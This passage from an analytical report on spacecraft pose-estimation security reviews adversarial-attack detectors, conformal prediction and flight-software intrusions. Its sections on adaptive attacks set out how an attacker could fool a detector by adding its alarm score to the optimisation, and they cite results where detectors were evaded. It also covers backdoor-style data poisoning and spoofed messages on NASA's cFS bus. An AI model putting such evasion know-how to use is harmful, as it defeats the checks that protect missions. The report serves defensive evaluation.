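Proofs also take a long time. Luo and Liu's network has about 657,000 parameters and works on 64 × 64 pixel images. On a server with 48 processor cores and eight graphics cards, their method took an average of 9 to 13 seconds per photograph with one object away from the airliner, and 2.3 to 4.2 minutes with four objects overlapping it, depending on the error limits. Luo and colleagues also verified a ResNet-18, which has about 12 million parameters and works on 256 × 256 pixel images. That took an average of 26 minutes per photograph for overlapping changes only 3 pixels wide, with looser error limits of 15° and 6, 6 and 30 metres. The ResNet-18 passed 94% of the time.

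An engineer would do this work before launch, so the speed of the chaser's computer does not matter. But each proof applies to only one photograph and its blends, and an approach produces thousands of new photographs. At 26 minutes each, verifying as many images as SPEED's synthetic set contains would take the server about nine months. Church and Nikolian's network is 70 times the size of that ResNet-18.

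## Can the spacecraft tell when its estimate should not be trusted?

If a chaser could recognise a bad pose estimate, it could ignore that estimate and fall back on something else, so its network would not have to be right every time. Researchers have tried two ways to do this. One is a detector trained to recognise attacked images. It did very well against the attack used to train it, but nobody has published a test against an attack designed to evade it. The other is conformal prediction, which puts a region around each estimate that should contain the true pose a chosen share of the time. In one November 2026 study, regions meant to contain the true orientation 90% of the time did so only 9–15% of the time under harsh light, even without an attack.

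### A detector that reads the network's explanations

The detector comes from *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, the study that also simulated the approach to Jason-1. It examines values inside the pose network instead of the image itself. Wang and colleagues start from SHAP values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs that produced it. The method borrows from game theory, where Shapley values share out a team's winnings according to what each player adds. For a network, the winnings are the difference between the current output and its average over a set of reference images:

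f(x) = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_n

Here φ_i is the SHAP value of input i. An exact calculation would compare the output with and without that input for every combination of the other inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra input. Wang and colleagues instead use DeepSHAP, a faster approximation, with 1,000 randomly chosen training images as the reference set.

The approximation still takes a lot of computation for whole images. A colour image of 744 × 480 pixels contains 1,071,360 numbers, and the pose network has nine outputs, so each frame would need about 9.6 million SHAP values. Wang and colleagues therefore treat as the input the 1,000 numbers, called activations, that feed the output layers, which reduces the total to 9,000 SHAP values per frame.

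A second network, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), takes these values as input. It processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The sequence here has nine items, one for each output of the pose network, and each item is a list of 1,000 SHAP values. The LSTM condenses the sequence into 100 numbers, and four further layers reduce those to a single classification, attacked or not. Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attack may disturb all nine outputs at once, so the relations between them could reveal it.

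The published LSTM detector judges each image separately, so it cannot spot inconsistencies over time, although a summary of the project on Research Plus, a British academic website, describes it as doing so. If the estimated position jumps five metres between two frames, the detector has no record of the earlier frame to compare with the new one. A navigation filter's gate has to catch that kind of error.

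#### What do the SHAP values add?

They may add very little to the activations themselves. The published diagram shows each output as a weighted sum of the 1,000 activations, with nothing after it. For a weighted sum, the SHAP value has a simple exact form:

φ_i = w_i(z_i − z̄_i)

where z_i is the activation, z̄_i its average over the reference images, and w_i its weight. If an activation is usually 0.5, is now 0.8, and has a weight of 2 metres in the distance output, it accounts for 0.6 metres of the difference from the average distance.

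The weights stay the same from image to image, so if the diagram is complete, the LSTM receives the same 1,000 activations nine times, scaled in nine different ways. The scaling may help training because it emphasises the activations that affect the pose most. The scaled values also need little computation, although Wang and colleagues report no timings and say only that the method could run fast enough. But in that case the detector is essentially a check for unusual activations, and researchers have tested such checks on image classifiers for years.

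### How good are the published results?

Wang and colleagues used SHAP values from 15,000 clean images and 15,000 attacked ones, training the detector on four-fifths of them and testing it on the rest. They made the attacked images with FGSM, in equal numbers at five strengths from ε = 0.01 to 0.5. The detector classified 99.90% of the test set correctly.

They then ran it on three new simulated approaches. After retraining both networks, they also ran it on 2,250 photographs of their scale model. The table gives the share of frames it classified correctly, with the simulated results averaged over the three approaches.

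| ε | Simulated approaches | Laboratory photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 97.67% | 90.44% |
| Average of the listed results | 99.52% | 97.78% |
| Average that Wang and colleagues state | 99.21% | 96.29% |

The stated averages do not match the listed results. Both are too low, so the mistake does not make the detector look better than it is, and the 2023 preprint has the same figures. The text also gives the length of each simulated approach as 2,500 frames, but covering 50 metres at 0.25 metres per frame would take only 200. The reported accuracies support the larger number, because they are all multiples of 0.02%, as expected from two runs of 2,500 frames, and a single run of 200 could not produce them. The step was probably 0.02 metres, as in the training data.

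These slips matter less than the narrowness of the tests, which used the same attack as the training, at the same five strengths. Neither training nor testing included a patch on the target or any of the three attacks that Khadka and colleagues had already used against a spacecraft pose network: iterative FGSM, AdvGAN and the optimisation-based attack.

FGSM is also an unusually easy attack to recognise, since it changes almost every pixel by the same amount. For the laboratory tests, Wang and colleagues replaced the background of each photograph with plain black before attacking it. An attacked frame would then have faint speckles in the background where a clean frame has none. A simple check for speckles there might have done nearly as well as the LSTM, but they did not report such a comparison. An attacker could avoid this check by leaving the background unchanged.

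The detector did worst at ε = 0.01, where it misclassified 215 of the 2,250 laboratory photographs. Most of those errors were probably missed attacks, not false alarms, because the clean photographs are the same at every ε and the detector made no mistakes on them in the runs at 0.1 and above. These misses matter because a stronger attack method than FGSM could do more damage with changes of the same size.

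### Why 99% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

Accuracy depends on the share of frames that are attacked, which was high in these tests. Each attack started with a probability of 0.2 and lasted five frames in simulation or ten in the laboratory. If that probability applied to every clean frame, about 56% of the simulated frames and 71% of the laboratory photographs were under attack. In an ordinary approach, the share would be zero or very close to it.

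Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. At the laboratory camera's rate of 30 frames a second, a ten-minute approach has 18,000 frames. If an attacker alters 15 of them, which often made the simulated chaser miss its goal, the detector raises about 15 true alarms and 180 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real. If 56% of frames were attacked, as in the simulated tests, over 99% of its alarms would be real.

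In that ten-minute approach, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.92% of the frames. This is better than the average that Wang and colleagues report, but the detector would miss every attack. Engineers therefore need the false-alarm rate and the detection rate separately, but the published tables combine them.

The false-alarm rate of this detector may be well below 1%. At ε = 0.5 it classified every simulated frame correctly, including what must have been thousands of clean ones. But even a rate of 0.1% would give 18 false alarms in ten minutes. The clean frames also looked much like the training images, and images from orbit will look different, so a detector that looks for unusual activations could easily classify glare from a solar panel as an attack.

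Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if errors were independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a reflection that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger dozens. With independent errors, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag three consecutive clean frames only about once in nine hours. Waiting for the third frame would take a tenth of a second.

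### Attacks aimed at the detector

A more serious doubt concerns attackers who know that the detector exists. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its calculation. Against a pose network with a detector, the attacker would look for a perturbation δ that makes this sum small:

J(f(x + δ), f(x) + Δ) + λ·D(x + δ)

The first term is the loss from the attacks on single images. It is small when the estimate has moved by the chosen offset Δ. D is the detector's alarm score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. The pose network and the LSTM are both differentiable, so an attacker with copies of both could use the same kind of optimiser as before.

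Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists ten detection methods that adaptive attackers evaded in early work, and thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 that all failed against similar strategies. Results for patches are more mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, but that a few hold up fairly well, mainly because their complex or random processing makes the attacker's optimisation difficult.

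In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran the most relevant recent experiment. They tested detectors for image classifiers by attacking each detector's own alarm score, changing each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. One detector used the classifier's internal activations, as the spacecraft detector appears to do. They also trained a separate network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both it and the classifier. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector caught when its alarm threshold wrongly rejected about 5% of clean images.

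| Detector and attack | Small photographs | House numbers | Larger photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation detector, iterative attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verifier, iterative attack | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier, optimisation-based attack | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The activation detector caught no attacks. On the small photographs, it scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones in about 97% of comparisons. The verifier did much better, almost entirely because it was trained against adaptive attacks. Without that training, it missed 99.8% of attacks. Even with it, the verifier missed more than half of the iterative attacks, and on two of the three sets of images it missed almost every optimisation-based attack, a type not included in its training.

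These detectors protected classifiers, so the percentages do not apply to spacecraft pose estimation. An attack on a pose might be harder to hide because it has to keep nine outputs plausible. It might also be easier to hide, because the attacker could aim for the activations that a clean image of the target at the false distance would produce. Those activations would be normal and would give the false estimate, so an attack that came close enough to them would fool both the pose network and the detector. Nobody appears to have tested whether a small perturbation can do this.

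A detector also has more chances to catch an attack that spans several frames. If a verifier caught 40% of attacked frames, each independently, it would almost certainly flag at least one frame in a 15-frame attack. But at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 30 frames a second, it would also raise 90 false alarms a minute, so one flagged frame would be very weak evidence of an attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that a credible evaluation attacks each detector directly, checks that the perturbations stay within their limits, and reports how often the attacks succeed. Their earlier paper, *GraphRectify* (2026), uses detector-aware attacks for the same reason. The spacecraft detector has not been tested this way. Its results are good evidence that it recognises ordinary FGSM, and it would be useful against an attacker who copied a standard method without knowing about the detector. The results are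 very weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who had a copy of it.

### Conformal prediction

A detector asks whether someone has altered the image. Conformal prediction deals with a more general problem, which is how wrong the estimate could be for any reason. It works with any trained network and needs only a set of labelled images that the network did not train on. The usual procedure is short:

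1. Engineers run the network on the labelled images, called the calibration set, and give each result a score that measures its error, such as the distance in metres between the estimated and true positions.
2. They sort the scores and choose a threshold τ. With n images and an allowed failure rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. In flight, the software reports every pose whose score would be at most τ.

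For 1,000 images and a failure rate of 10%, the position is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so τ is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.4 metres, the software draws a sphere of that radius around each estimated position.

The guarantee holds if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. In practice, they have to come from the same source. The new image's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 possible places in the order, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This requires no assumption about how the network works or how its errors vary.

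The 90% is also an average over images, so the region can contain the true value more often for easy images than for difficult ones. In simulated tests, one such sphere contained the true position for 93% of the nearest fifth of targets and 81% of the farthest fifth.

#### Confident and wrong under real light

Those two figures come from *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026), which measures the effect of calibrating on synthetic images when the flight images are real. Dolgov trained a ResNet-50 to output the pose directly from SPEED+ images, calibrated its regions on 1,000 fresh synthetic images, and tested them on the photographs of the Tango mock-up.

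On other synthetic images, regions meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so at about that rate. On photographs, the orientation regions from the networks Dolgov had adapted most fully to the task contained the true orientation for only 21–38% of images in diffuse light (lightbox) and 9–15% in harsh light (sunlamp). Because τ was fixed in advance, the regions had not grown with the errors. A navigation filter would have received wrong poses with the same stated uncertainty as correct ones.

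A wider region would restore the coverage but would no longer be useful. Dolgov's orientation region is a cone of possible rotations around the estimate. The share of all orientations that lie within an angle θ is

(θ − sin θ)/π

with θ in radians. The original cones had an angle of about 0.5 radians, or 29°, and held less than 1% of all orientations. To cover 90% of the harshly lit photographs, one version of the network would have needed an angle of about 160°, and the cone would have held 78% of them. Dolgov also tried updating some of the network's internal statistics on unlabelled photographs. This made the estimates more accurate, but coverage in harsh light rose only to 11–20%.

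Coverage fell this far partly because the network was weak. Its average attitude error on the photographs was between 57° and 88°, compared with less than 2° in Church and Nikolian's work, and Dolgov calls it a diagnostic baseline that should not be deployed for navigation. The best networks might not lose as much coverage, but the same problem applies to any network that makes larger errors on photographs than on the synthetic images used for calibration.

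Dolgov explains why the two best-known statistical methods for calibration sets that do not match the new images are unsuitable here. One gives more weight to the calibration images that most resemble the new ones, which works only if the two kinds of image overlap, and these hardly do. The other adjusts the threshold whenever a region turns out not to contain the true pose, which a chaser approaching a dead satellite never has access to.

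#### Calibrating on translated images

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, found a practical way to reduce the problem. They used a keypoint network, and their score for an image is the largest of the keypoint errors after multiplying each by the network's confidence in that point:

s = max over k of p_k‖y_k − q_k‖

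Here q_k is the estimated position of keypoint k in the image, y_k its true position, and p_k the confidence. The threshold gives each keypoint a disc of radius τ/p_k, so halving the confidence doubles the radius. The pose region consists of every pose that puts all eleven keypoints inside their discs.

Sometimes no pose fits and the region is empty, which the software can treat as a warning. The dangerous case is a region that contains some poses but not the true one. Chenni and colleagues call this a silent failure, because nothing in the output shows that the estimate is wrong.

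Their solution changes only the calibration set. An image-translation network redraws each synthetic image in the style of the photographs, with their glare, noise and shadows. The spacecraft's outline stays in place, so the known pose is still correct, and the keypoint errors on the redrawn images are closer to those on real photographs. The table shows results for one of the two translation networks they tried.

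| Intended coverage and calibration images | Lightbox: covered | Lightbox: silent failures | Sunlamp: covered | Sunlamp: silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, synthetic | 80.4% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 18.1% |
| 90%, translated | 93.6% | 2.9% | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| 70%, synthetic | 10.4% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| 70%, translated | 92.1% | 1.3% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

Chenni and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in silent failures from up to 43.5% to at most 3.3%, where the second figure comes from the other translation network. Both are the worst results across several settings. The 43.5% is for an intended coverage of 70%. At an intended coverage of 90%, silent failures fell from 8.0% or 18.1% to about 3%, which is still a large gain and needed no labelled photographs.

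Translated calibration also makes the regions much larger. In the examples Chenni and colleagues show at 90%, the typical radius of a disc grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The one-metre target from earlier spans 300 pixels at a distance of 10 metres. If each edge could be 100 pixels from its estimated position, the target could span anything from 100 to 500 pixels, and its distance could be anything from 6 to 30 metres. Such a region very probably contains the true pose, but it is too large for a chaser to steer by. Chenni and colleagues suggest asking for lower coverage, since translated calibration gave about 90% coverage even when they asked for 70%, with discs of 26 to 29 pixels.

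The test conditions also favoured the method, because the translation networks learned the style of the photographs from the test images themselves, though without their poses. Before a mission, an operator might have only laboratory photographs of a mock-up, and the light in orbit could differ. Chenni and colleagues state that their results carry no formal guarantee for other targets or lighting. Translation also did not help at every setting. When they asked for 95% coverage, ordinary synthetic calibration achieved nearly 97% on both sets, while translated calibration fell slightly short. Infinite Orbits, the company behind the planned Tom & Jerry flight, helped to fund the work, so at least one operator takes the problem seriously.

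### What an attacker does to the guarantee

Neither study tests an attack, but an attack would break the guarantee. The counting argument holds only if the new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, and an attacker chooses the image to make its score high. In the linear example, changes of 0.01 per pixel moved the estimated position by half a metre. If τ is 0.4 metres and the network is otherwise accurate, the true position lies outside the sphere for almost every attacked image. The sphere keeps its normal size, so it gives no warning of these failures.

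Translated calibration offers no protection against a pattern calculated to attack the network, because it prepares the threshold only for a change of lighting. Empty regions offer some protection because they reveal keypoints that contradict one another, which might expose a clumsy attack. But an attack that moves all the keypoints consistently can pass, as it can with RANSAC, because some pose still fits them. An attacker might also raise the network's confidence, which would shrink the discs around the false points.

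#### Adding a margin for the attacker

Adversarially robust conformal methods try to restore the guarantee for every perturbation up to a chosen size ε. As *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains, if such a perturbation can raise the score by at most M, engineers raise the threshold from τ to τ + M. In the linear example, M is 0.5 metres, so the sphere's radius grows from 0.4 to 0.9 metres. The sphere then again contains the true position at least 90% of the time, with or without such an attack.

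M is hard to find for a real network. Many methods use smoothing, which averages the score over noisy copies of the image. After a mathematical rescaling, the averaged score cannot change by more than the size of the perturbation divided by σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it grows with the number of pixels. If every pixel in a 224 × 224 image changes by 0.01, the size is 2.24. Even with heavy noise (σ = 0.5), the margin is then about 4.5 on a scale where a standard deviation is 1, and the region would include almost every answer. Averaging also takes many passes through the network, although *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes a version that needs only one noisy copy.

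*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that best suits pose estimation. It was the first of these methods to handle numerical outputs as well as categories, and to handle attacks limited by how much they change each pixel. One version does all the extra computation before flight, so it adds no work for the chaser's computer. For every calibration image, verification software calculates an upper bound on the score under any allowed perturbation, and engineers set the threshold from these bounds instead of the ordinary scores. An image attacked within the allowed limits can't score higher than the bound for its clean original, so the counting argument holds again.

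The work on the ground could take a very long time. Luo and colleagues needed 26 minutes per photograph for a far narrower set of changes, and at that rate 1,000 calibration images would take 18 days. Jeary and colleagues tested numerical outputs only on simulated control tasks, not on camera images.

In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) obtain the margin with almost no computation by designing the network so that its output cannot change faster than its input. The method worked on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but they demonstrated it only for classification. An operator would have to build and train a pose network under this restriction, which might make it less accurate. Massena and colleagues also found a mathematical error in the guarantees of two earlier papers, which is a reason to check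 such proofs carefully before a mission depends on one.

A less demanding option is to calibrate on attacked images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that this can keep a classifier's coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths, for instance between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%. Engineers have to guess the range because they do not know how strong a real attack will be. Qian and Xing also used FGSM both to calibrate and to test, so their experiments share the main weakness of the spacecraft detector's experiments.

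All of these methods assume that, without an attack, the flight images would match the calibration images. Dolgov's results show how badly that assumption can fail. A spacecraft would need both a correction for real light and an added margin for the attacker. In some of Chenni and colleagues' examples, the region was already too large to steer by with the correction alone. Nobody appears to have published a method that combines the two for pose estimation. A limit of ε per pixel would also not cover a pattern painted on the target, because paint can turn a white panel black.

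## What does hardening only the model leave exposed?

Hardening a pose network helps only against attacks that reach it as altered images. An intruder who can write to the chaser's computer could, for example, replace the network, feed it false pictures or overwrite the pose it produces. This argument rests mainly on how spacecraft software works. The two demonstrations published in support of it used neither a pose network nor a hardened model.

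Thummala and colleagues reviewed earlier research on attacks against machine learning in space. They object that Khadka and colleagues considered only adversarial defences, and left out intrusions into the ground segment and compromised suppliers. They also fault the study for not using simulated flight software and for not examining how an attacker would reach the network. They make the same complaint about studies of attacks involving aerial photographs, cloud detection from orbit and drone guidance.

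Thummala and colleagues call the defences in the 2022 study "software-based", which is slightly misleading, because protecting a ground station also takes a lot of software. They are really distinguishing the neural network from the rest of the mission.

### Three assumptions behind a model-level defence

Adversarial training, attack detectors and conformal regions all deal with the step from image to pose. They protect the chaser only if three things are true:

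1. The weights on board are the ones that engineers tested.
2. The image that reaches the network came from the camera.
3. The pose that the network produces reaches the guidance software unchanged.

An intruder could break the first assumption by changing only the constant that a direct-regression network adds to its range output, making every range half a metre too long. Any earlier tests, proofs and conformal thresholds would then no longer apply to the network on board. The SHAP-based detector would probably not raise an alarm either, because it uses the activations scaled by their weights, and the intruder would have changed neither.

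An intruder who breaks the second assumption can mislead the network without an adversarial perturbation. If the target is 10 metres away, the intruder could substitute an ordinary rendered image of it at 12 metres. The network would output 12 metres, which is the right answer for that image. Adversarial training would not help, because it prepares a network for changes of at most ε per pixel. A more accurate network would estimate the false distance more precisely. However, the intruder would need a good 3D model of the target and enough computing power to render images as fast as the camera takes them.

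Breaking the third assumption is simpler because the intruder only has to overwrite the pose itself. The network's quality then makes no difference. The navigation filter might still reject a sudden jump, but a slow drift could pass its gate.

The second and third assumptions are weak in at least one widely used system. NASA's core Flight System (cFS) is open-source flight software in which onboard programs exchange messages over a shared software bus. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) reports that this bus checks a message's format but not which program sent it. In the paper's simulation, a rogue component switched off a satellite's star tracker and sent false attitude data in its place, which the ground software accepted as genuine. The simulated attack assumed a well-informed insider at a supplier, and the study did not test a camera or a pose network.

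Standard lists of attacks on machine learning cover only part of this problem. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists six capabilities an attacker might have against a predictive model. Control of the model would break the first assumption, and control of its inputs would break the second. None of the six covers changing the model's output on its way to other software, because NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to conventional cybersecurity.

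### Where an attack enters and where it takes effect

*Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures* (Castanon Remy and Xu, 2025) distinguishes an attack's entry point, the part of the system the attacker penetrates, from its impact point, where the effect appears. The table gives five examples from the taxonomy.

| Attack | Entry point | Impact point |
|---|---|---|
| Malware uploaded to a spacecraft | usually the ground segment | spacecraft |
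| Component compromised before installation | spacecraft | spacecraft |
| Malformed radio packet that exploits a software flaw | spacecraft | spacecraft |
| False entries in a database of objects in orbit | ground segment | ground segment, with possible effects in space |
| False satellite-navigation signals | radio link | user's receiver |

A pose network's defences do not necessarily block the first three attacks, even though the network is on the spacecraft and so can be at or near their impact point. Malware from the ground arrives through the radio and the onboard computer, and never has to pass through the camera.

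The labels are too coarse to show where a model-level defence would help. A tampered camera component and a misleading pattern in front of the camera would both be labelled with entry and impact points on the spacecraft, yet a hardened network might resist the pattern but could not stop a component that overwrote its output. Castanon Remy and Xu acknowledge that some of their entries are no more detailed than this. For a pose network, engineers would need separate labels for at least the camera, the software bus, the stored weights and the guidance software.

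### Six factors that shape the threat

Which attacks should a particular mission expect? Thummala and colleagues start from the type of AI. A pose network is predictive, and they consider altered inputs the main threat to predictive systems. They then name six factors:

1. Mission and context. A rocket landing on a drone ship has most to fear from altered markings on the deck, while the theft of its training data would hardly affect the landing. A rendezvous is similar, because the main danger is a wrong estimate.
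2. Limited resources. Small onboard computers favour simpler models, which may be easier to mislead. An attacker could also drain the spacecraft's power by making it do needless computation, and a slow downlink could delay discovery.
3. How and where the model learns. When engineers train a model on the ground and load it before launch, an attacker can tamper with it there and never needs to reach the radio uplink. Training in flight, which Park and D'Amico have tested for pose networks, adds a process on board that an attacker could disrupt.
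4. Storage. EEPROM, a type of small rewritable memory, suits settings and a few parameters, while solid-state drives can hold whole models and are therefore the main target for tampering. At two bytes per weight, Church and Nikolian's network would take up about 1.7 gigabytes, so it would need the larger kind of storage.
5. Access to command and data handling, the subsystem that carries out commands and installs updates. An attacker with write access could alter or delete the model directly. Commercial services that rent out ground stations to remote users may make such access easier to gain.
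6. Exposure of the model. An insider could leak the weights, and a maintenance port that answers queries could allow a black-box attack.

The list gives sensible questions for a design review, but Thummala and colleagues do not measure the factors or explain how to combine them. The fifth factor matters most to their criticism, because an attacker with write access can bypass whatever robustness the network has.

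In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues (2026) try to turn such factors into scores for five uses of machine learning, none of them pose estimation. One type of model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) was among the top risks in four of the five uses, with an average score of 8.42. A type of input manipulation was among the top risks in two, with an average of 7.99. Their method rates how easily an attacker could reach each part of the system, giving the ground segment 0.7 and the spacecraft's core systems 0.1. Model poisoning stayed near the top when they varied some of their ratings, but they describe the ratings as heuristic rather than measured probabilities. The scores support the view that tampering deserves at least as much attention as altered images, though they do not show how often either would succeed against a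 chaser.

### Two demonstrations in NASA's flight software

Thummala and colleagues also ran two attacks in a cFS simulation, using OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing AI with flight software. In both cases they assumed that the attacker had already broken in.

#### A raised learning rate

The first attack used sensor data from a suborbital flight of New Shepard, Blue Origin's reusable rocket. A simple model learned to predict one component of the rocket's change in velocity from other velocity and angle measurements, as part of a landing-navigation program. It learned by repeating the step

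θ_new = θ − η·∇J

Here θ is the model's weights, ∇J is the derivatives of its error with respect to those weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The malware raised η to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model.

A step that is too large overshoots the best value and can end further from it than it started. For a model with one weight, θ, and an error of J = 5θ², the derivative is 10θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − 10η. At η = 0.05 the multiplier is 0.5, and the error shrinks. At η = 0.5 it is −4, so the error grows 16-fold with every step and is about 10²⁴ times larger after 20 steps.

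The published errors are of that order:

| Learning rate | Label in the study | Mean squared error, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | normal | 0 |
| 0.05 | normal | 3 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | normal | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.5 | normal | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.62 | attacked | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.9 | attacked | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

Three of the four "normal" models were already useless, so the fair comparison is between the attacked models and the one trained at 0.001. The attack clearly ruined the model, but a basic check for impossible velocities would catch predictions this bad, since the square root of the largest error is about nine trillion. Thummala and colleagues infer that a spacecraft could go off course or fail to land, but they report prediction error, not the results of a simulated landing.

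The attack also needs a model that someone will retrain. An intruder has a learning rate to raise in flight only if the pose network keeps training during the approach, rather than running with fixed weights.

Thummala and colleagues call this a poisoning attack, which they define as introducing malicious data into the training set. NIST also uses "data poisoning" for attacks that insert or modify training samples. But the malware changed a setting, not the data, so "sabotage of the training process" is a better description. Checking the training images would not reveal the attack.

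#### Noise in the landing images

For the second attack, Thummala and colleagues took video of NASA's Perseverance rover descending to Mars and cut it to the period when the navigation system was calculating a safe place to land. A crater classifier stood in for that system. Malware added noise to each frame before the classifier received it, replacing each pixel value x with a random draw from a Poisson distribution:

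y ~ Poisson(x)

The draws have a mean of x and a standard deviation of √x. The classifier identified unsafe landing spots with more than 50% confidence without the noise, but could not identify the craters when the noise was added. Thummala and colleagues show this in example frames and do not give detection rates.

The strength of this noise depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the formula does not specify. On a scale of 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel would typically change by about 11 levels, close to the noise already present in the SPEED images. On a scale of 0 to 1, about 61% of mid-grey pixels would turn black and the rest would reach or exceed full brightness, which would ruin almost any picture.

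Thummala and colleagues used random noise in the crater test rather than an optimised perturbation because it was simpler, and they name FGSM as a less visible alternative. The test is therefore better evidence of how the classifier handles a poor image than of how well it resists a skilled attacker.

#### What the demonstrations support

Both demonstrations illustrate what malicious code could do once it was running beside a model. The first changed how the model learned, and the second changed the input it received. Most attack studies cover only attacks on the image file, so these demonstrations fill part of the gap that Thummala and colleagues identified. But both started with the malicious code already in place, and breaking in may be the hardest part of a real attack.

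Neither demonstration involved a rendezvous or tested a model-level defence, so they do not show such a defence failing. A more direct test would run an adversarially trained pose network in cFS and alter its images and outputs on the software bus. Given the three assumptions, the training would probably make little difference, but the experiment could show whether the navigation filter or other flight software detected the changes.

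### A floor on the risk

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the other routes could matter. Suppose an image attack has a 2% chance of ruining a rendezvous, an intrusion through the ground segment has a 1% chance, and the two are independent. The total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.01) = 0.0298

or about 3.0%. The table shows what different measures would achieve.

| Measure | Risk from image attack | Risk from ground intrusion | Total risk |
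|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Model defence stops 90% of image attacks | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Model defence stops every image attack | 0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Model defence stops 90%, and ground security stops half of intrusions | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Ground security stops every intrusion, with no model defence | 2% | 0% | 2.0% |

Suppose image attacks carry a 2% risk and intrusions a 1% risk. No model-level defence can take the total below 1%, because the risk from intrusions remains. A defence that stops 90% of image attacks would lower the total by 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the 1 point gained from perfect ground security. After that, perfecting the defence would lower the total by only another 0.2 points, while halving the intrusions would lower it by 0.5. If the two starting risks were swapped, perfect ground security would be worth more than the 90% defence.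 Some risk from intrusions would remain under any such figures, but its size depends on real probabilities that nobody appears to have measured.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Weber and Franke (2024), in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, consider insiders who can manipulate a model's input data the most likely source of adversarial examples. Such an insider might well be able to tamper with something else if the image attack failed. Suppose half of the 2% risk from images comes from such insiders. A defence that stops 90% of image attacks would reduce only the other half of that risk, and the total would fall from 3.0% to about 2.1% instead of 1.2%.

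Some attacks also need both routes. SPARTA's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), an entry in the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, describes poisoned training data that leaves a model working normally until a particular pattern appears in its images. The attacker poisons the data on the ground, then triggers the effect through the camera.

### What the criticism leaves out

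A narrow study can be sound within its scope. Khadka and colleagues set out to examine attacks on learning methods, with pose estimation as the example, not to secure a whole mission. NIST limits the scope of its own work in a similar way. It also explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, so the results can be useful even if few real attackers would have the model's weights.

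The criticism is stronger when it is about how likely the attack is. The attacker in the 2022 study knew the network's weights and could change any pixel of a digital image. Outside a laboratory, an attacker would often have to break into a system, or have an insider's help, to learn the weights or alter the images. The success rates therefore describe what could happen after an intrusion, and a mission planner also needs to know how hard the intrusion would be.

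In 2024, Weber and Franke found separate SPARTA entries for poisoned training data and false sensor readings. Part of Thummala and colleagues' wider criticism, that SPARTA covered attacks on AI only as a way to avoid detection, was therefore incomplete even then. The current entry on training data also covers guidance aids and simulated scenes, both relevant to a pose network that learns from rendered images. Most of its eight countermeasures, such as limiting what each program may do and isolating critical functions, apply to the wider system, so the catalogue now largely supports the case for looking beyond the model.

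Securing the ground segment and the onboard software would still leave the system exposed to attacks on what the camera sees. A satellite's owner could paint a misleading pattern on it, or another spacecraft could shine a light into the chaser's lens. The pose could then be wrong even if all three assumptions held: the weights were the tested ones, the image came from the camera, and the estimate reached the guidance software unchanged. Authenticating every onboard message would not help, because the messages would all be genuine.

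Castanon Remy and Xu's taxonomy leaves out misleading patterns placed in front of a navigation camera. Its "deception" category covers only satellite-navigation receivers, and its "dazzling" entry covers only optical receivers used for communication. An engineer who used the taxonomy as a checklist could therefore protect the radio links and the computers without considering what appears in front of the camera.

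## How could an attacker reach the model through ground systems or suppliers?

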